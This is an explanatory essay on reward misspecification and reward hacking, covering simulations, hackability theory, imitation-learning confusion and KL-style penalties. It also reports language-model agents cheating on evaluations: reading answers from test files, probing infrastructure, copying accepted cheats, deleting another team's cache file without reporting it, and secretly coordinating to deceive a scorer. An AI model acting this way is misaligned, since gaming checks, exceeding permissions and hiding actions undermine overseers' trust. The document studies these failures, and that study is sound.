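In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained networks of very different sizes on each flawed reward, then scored them on the reward the designer intended.

| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Did larger networks do worse on the intended reward? |
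|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
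| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes, gradually |

The third row shows how a sensible-looking reward fails. A trained policy controls a car joining a motorway, and the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and letting the new car in slows everyone to 25. If the new car stops on the slip road instead, the average over all 21 cars is 28.6, so the reward is higher even though the car never joins the motorway. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop.

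A designer who tested only small networks would have seen nothing wrong. Comparing the flawed and intended rewards across episodes would not have helped much either, because in most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, episodes that scored higher on one also tended to score higher on the other. So a designer may have to check a reward again after switching to a larger network, even if the task is the same.

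Wrong weights caused harm in one case out of four, while measuring the wrong thing caused harm in three out of four. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to think about what to measure before spending weeks on the weights.

The insulin case also shows that people can disagree about the intended reward. Larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. A patient who can easily afford insulin might not call this an error.

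### Why almost any simplified reward can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can be sure that a simplified reward is safe. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its return under the simplified one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

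The simplified reward is unhackable if no move from one policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises it while lowering the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding can also make a reward hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a reward of 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more to the owner than the other two rooms together.

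These safe cases assume that the robot follows a fixed plan. Most trained policies choose actions with some randomness, which removes nearly all the safe cases. Suppose a robot can do nothing, wipe the table or clear the dishes, which are worth 0, 1 and 3 points to the host, and the reward gives 1 point only for clearing the dishes. This reward never ranks a worse plan above a better one. But a robot that clears the dishes one night in ten and otherwise does nothing gets a higher average reward than one that wipes the table every night (0.1 versus 0), even though it is worth less to the host (0.3 versus 1).

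Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens generally. If the policy can be any random mixture of actions, a simplified reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that score near the maximum on the simplified reward does not help. But any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour has some simplified reward that is unhackable and not trivial.

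Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a reward for washing dishes as hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, although no dishwashing robot is likely to find that policy in training. A hackable reward therefore need not lead to hacking. But the theorem does mean that a designer cannot write a narrow reward for one job and prove that maximising it never conflicts with anything else people value. The theorem applies equally to rewards inferred from demonstrations, which Skalse and colleagues call almost certainly hackable.

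### What a clone learns by accident

Behavioural cloning has no reward to exploit, but a clone copies its demonstrators' bad habits. It can also show causal confusion, predicting the demonstrator's actions correctly but from the wrong cue.

A clone can mistake an effect of the driver's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light and the brake go together almost perfectly in the recordings, so a clone that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. When that clone drives by itself, the light stays off because nobody has braked, and the clone doesn't stop for pedestrians. A clone that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road, so it drives better despite having less information.

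The clone's own last action can mislead it in the same way. Suppose a recording shows a driver waiting at a red light for 50 steps and then driving for 50. The rule "do whatever you did last time" predicts 99 of the 100 steps if the first one counts as correct. A car that follows this rule never leaves the light. Testing the clone on more recordings would not reveal the problem, because the rule is just as accurate on them. The designer has to run the clone, or ask the demonstrator what to do in the states it reaches, to find out which cue matters.

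If a robot always starts moving just after its teammate does, a clone may learn to use the teammate's movement as the signal to go. This kind of error probably gets more likely with more agents, because four teammates provide four such signals. All of them can become useless when the team changes.

### What the score leaves out

A reward for winning or passing a test doesn't specify how the agent should do it, so an agent can hack the reward by exploiting bugs in the simulator. Pan and colleagues rewarded some agents in the game *Riverraid* for surviving without shooting. These agents found a bug that kept their plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

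Unwritten norms are another source of error. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and it finished without reporting the deletion.

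Gray Swan's reward-hacking test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines these figures with others from Faisal's report of December 2026.

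| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in cheating rates mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are real and occur even between models from the same company. The test does not show which method of specifying tasks is safer, because developers train such models on both demonstrations and rewards, and the test does not separate the two. But the best models rarely cheat, so using rewards does not make the error unavoidable.

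Stating an unwritten norm explicitly can reduce violations of it. Kouremetis (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats* with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, where a model passes by finding a hidden piece of text. Without any instruction about cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the evaluation's files. A longer prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.

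Eight of the models still passed some tasks by cheating under that prompt, and four models cheated more than before. The kind of cheating also changed, from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Sony's racing agents likewise kept finding ways around the engineers' rules about blame for collisions.

Estimates like these also depend on who checks for cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to check recordings, and treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. Kouremetis mentions an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, that found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from one cybersecurity benchmark.

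### One cheat among 256 agents

Adding agents can spread these errors, because agents that share work can copy each other's shortcuts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 language-model agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one visible test that expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

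For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the round after the first cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

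That comparison alone doesn't prove that the agents copied each other, since cheats may also cluster on problems where cheating is easy. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Vaid planted different numbers of cheats in a shared record of teammates' work, each labeled as accepted by the automatic check.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
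| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Copying was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one.

Team size by itself had almost no effect. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. The number of teammates whose work each agent sees is what matters. Suppose one agent in a hundred cheats without seeing anyone else do it. An agent that sees six neighbours then has about a 6% chance of seeing a cheat, however large the network is. If all 256 agents read one shared record, the chance is 92%.

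A planted cheat is much like a demonstration because it shows the agent a method that passes. The label adds something like a reward. Even describing the reward had an effect. A single agent cheated in 30 of 68 cases when its instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents in teams, with an empty record and without that sentence, cheated in 4 of 68. Both groups had the same rule against cheating.

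Rejecting the cheats did not stop all agents from copying them. In one experiment, a reviewing model rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Early warnings from honest agents worked better. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning.

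All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and five of the six main models came from OpenAI. But agents have also shared shortcuts outside such experiments. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to stay isolated from each other during a cybersecurity benchmark, but exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

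### Putting a reward and demonstrations together

Since a reward invites exploits and a clone repeats its teachers' limits, many projects use each to correct the other. The usual way is the one piKL used for Diplomacy, which is to maximise the reward minus a KL penalty. For a single choice among actions $a$, the objective is

$$\sum_a \pi(a)R(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(a)}$$

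Here $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the cloned policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has the same form as piKL's. To see why, define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{demo}}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R(a) = \lambda \ln\big(\pi^*(a)/\pi_{\text{demo}}(a)\big) + \lambda \ln Z$. Substituting this for $R(a)$ turns the objective into

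$$\lambda \ln Z \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose the reward has a loophole that earns 5 points, the demonstrators use it 1% of the time, and everything else earns 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the loophole's weight is $0.01 \times e^5 = 1.48$, compared with 0.99 for everything else, so the agent uses it 60% of the time. With $\lambda = 5$, the loophole's weight is 0.027, and the agent uses it 2.7% of the time.

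A strong penalty also makes the agent slow to adopt real improvements. The last column of the table covers a separate choice, in which a useful action earns 1 point more than the alternatives and the demonstrators take it 30% of the time.

| $\lambda$ | Uses the loophole | Takes the useful action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 76% |
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
| 2 | 11% | 41% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 34% |

No $\lambda$ in the table gives both a low number in the middle column and a high one in the right column. The formula distinguishes actions only by their reward and how often demonstrators chose them, so it gives a loophole and a good new move the same probability if they are equally rare and earn the same reward. The right $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the reward. If the loophole is worth 50 points instead of 5, the agent uses it 99.6% of the time even with $\lambda = 5$.

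AlphaStar and Diplodocus both did better with this penalty, but their main reward was the result of the game. So their success is only weak evidence that the penalty would stop an agent from exploiting a badly written reward.

### Is unusual behaviour a sign of hacking?

The penalty can catch exploits only if they differ from what demonstrators do. Pan and colleagues tested a related idea in their traffic and COVID-19 simulations. They measured how far other policies' action probabilities were from those of a policy that people had checked and trusted, and used the distance to pick out the policies that did badly on the intended reward.

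No single measure worked on every task. When measured by average distance, a problematic policy looked more unusual than an acceptable one 89% of the time in a simulated motorway bottleneck, but only 45% of the time in the COVID-19 simulation, slightly worse than guessing. Using the range of distances within an episode instead raised the COVID-19 figure to 88% but gave only 57% on one of the traffic tasks. These percentages are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies.

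In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) define reward hacking by comparison with a trusted reference policy, such as an ordinary human driver. They assume that the written reward correlates with the true one as long as the agent behaves like the reference policy. The written reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The car that refuses to merge is hacking in this sense, because ordinary drivers produce shorter commutes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in one of its proofs and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

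This definition leads to a different penalty from the KL penalty, which compares actions one state at a time and can miss the lasting effects of a single choice. Suppose one driver in a thousand leaves the motorway at a certain exit, and a policy always does. The KL penalty for that turn is $\lambda \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\lambda$. If the policy then drives along the side road just as people there do, it incurs no further penalty, however long it stays.

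Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how much time the two policies spend in each state, taking each action. Their measure is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

where $\mu$ is the share of time. If the policy spends 90% of its time on a side road where people spend 0.09% of theirs, $\chi^2$ is about 900.

The measure comes with a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the written and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

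$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{written gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

This is because the written reward can be split into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder unrelated to it. The square root is the most the policy could have gained from the remainder by changing where it spends its time. With $r = 0.9$ and the side road's $\chi^2$ of 900, the written reward would have to rise by more than 13 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any true gain. If the policy only raises its time in the fast lane from 50% to 60%, $\chi^2$ is 0.04 and a rise of 0.1 standard deviations is enough.

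In four test settings, this penalty reduced reward hacking more than the KL penalty on actions did. It is harder to calculate, because the designer has to estimate how often each policy visits each state. It also requires the designer to know the correlation, or at least not overestimate it by much.

The reference policy can also be faulty. It is usually a clone, which gives some probability to actions its teachers would never take. Suppose the teachers never use a loophole worth 10 points, but the clone gives it a probability of 0.1%. If the formula contained the teachers' probabilities, the agent would never use the loophole, but with the clone's probabilities and $\lambda = 1$, the agent uses it 96% of the time. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell make a general version of this argument in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), and show that the problem gets worse in new situations,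 where a sensible predictor has to give some probability to many kinds of behaviour.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda earlier proposed a more careful way to imitate. The agent keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator, takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. If one model gives two actions 70% and 30% and another gives them 50% each, the agent acts alone 80% of the time. If one gives them 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, it acts alone only 20% of the time. Staying safe therefore requires the most human attention just after a change, when the models disagree most.

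### When the task leaves the demonstrations behind

A KL penalty discourages rare actions whether or not they are harmful, and after the task changes, the right action may be one that demonstrators rarely took. Suppose the people at the dinner table carried dishes to a tub on the left 99% of the time and to the right 1% of the time, and the host has now moved the tub to the right. Carrying a dish to the right earns 5 points. These numbers match the loophole example, so with $\lambda = 5$ the robot goes to the right tub only 2.7% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the designer has to lower $\lambda$ to about 0.66, but the robot would then use any loophole with the same reward and rarity just as often.

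The difficulty grows with the number of unfamiliar steps. If the new route needs ten consecutive moves, each of which demonstrators made 1% of the time, the penalties add up to $10\lambda \ln 100$, or about $46\lambda$. The reward at the end has to be at least that large for the new route to become as likely as the old one.

Extra agents have the same effect if each one must change its behaviour. When each robot needs one such move, the total penalty is about $9\lambda$ for two robots and $46\lambda$ for ten. A fixed reward of 5 points for clearing the table may be enough for the small team but far too little for the large one.

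In states unlike any in the recordings, the clone's probabilities are only guesses, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards them. If a car has drifted onto the verge and the clone happens to assign a high probability to going straight on, the policy is penalised for steering back to the road.

Designers can reduce $\lambda$ gradually while the agent practises the new task, much as Carroll and colleagues faded out their shaping rewards in *Overcooked*. This makes sense only if somebody has checked the reward for the new task, since the demonstrations no longer protect against its flaws. Recording new demonstrations keeps that protection but takes human time. Sometimes the designer can instead drop the penalty only for the behaviour that has to change. When the tub moves, for example, the designer could keep the penalty on how the robot grips the dishes and drop it on where the robot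 carries them.
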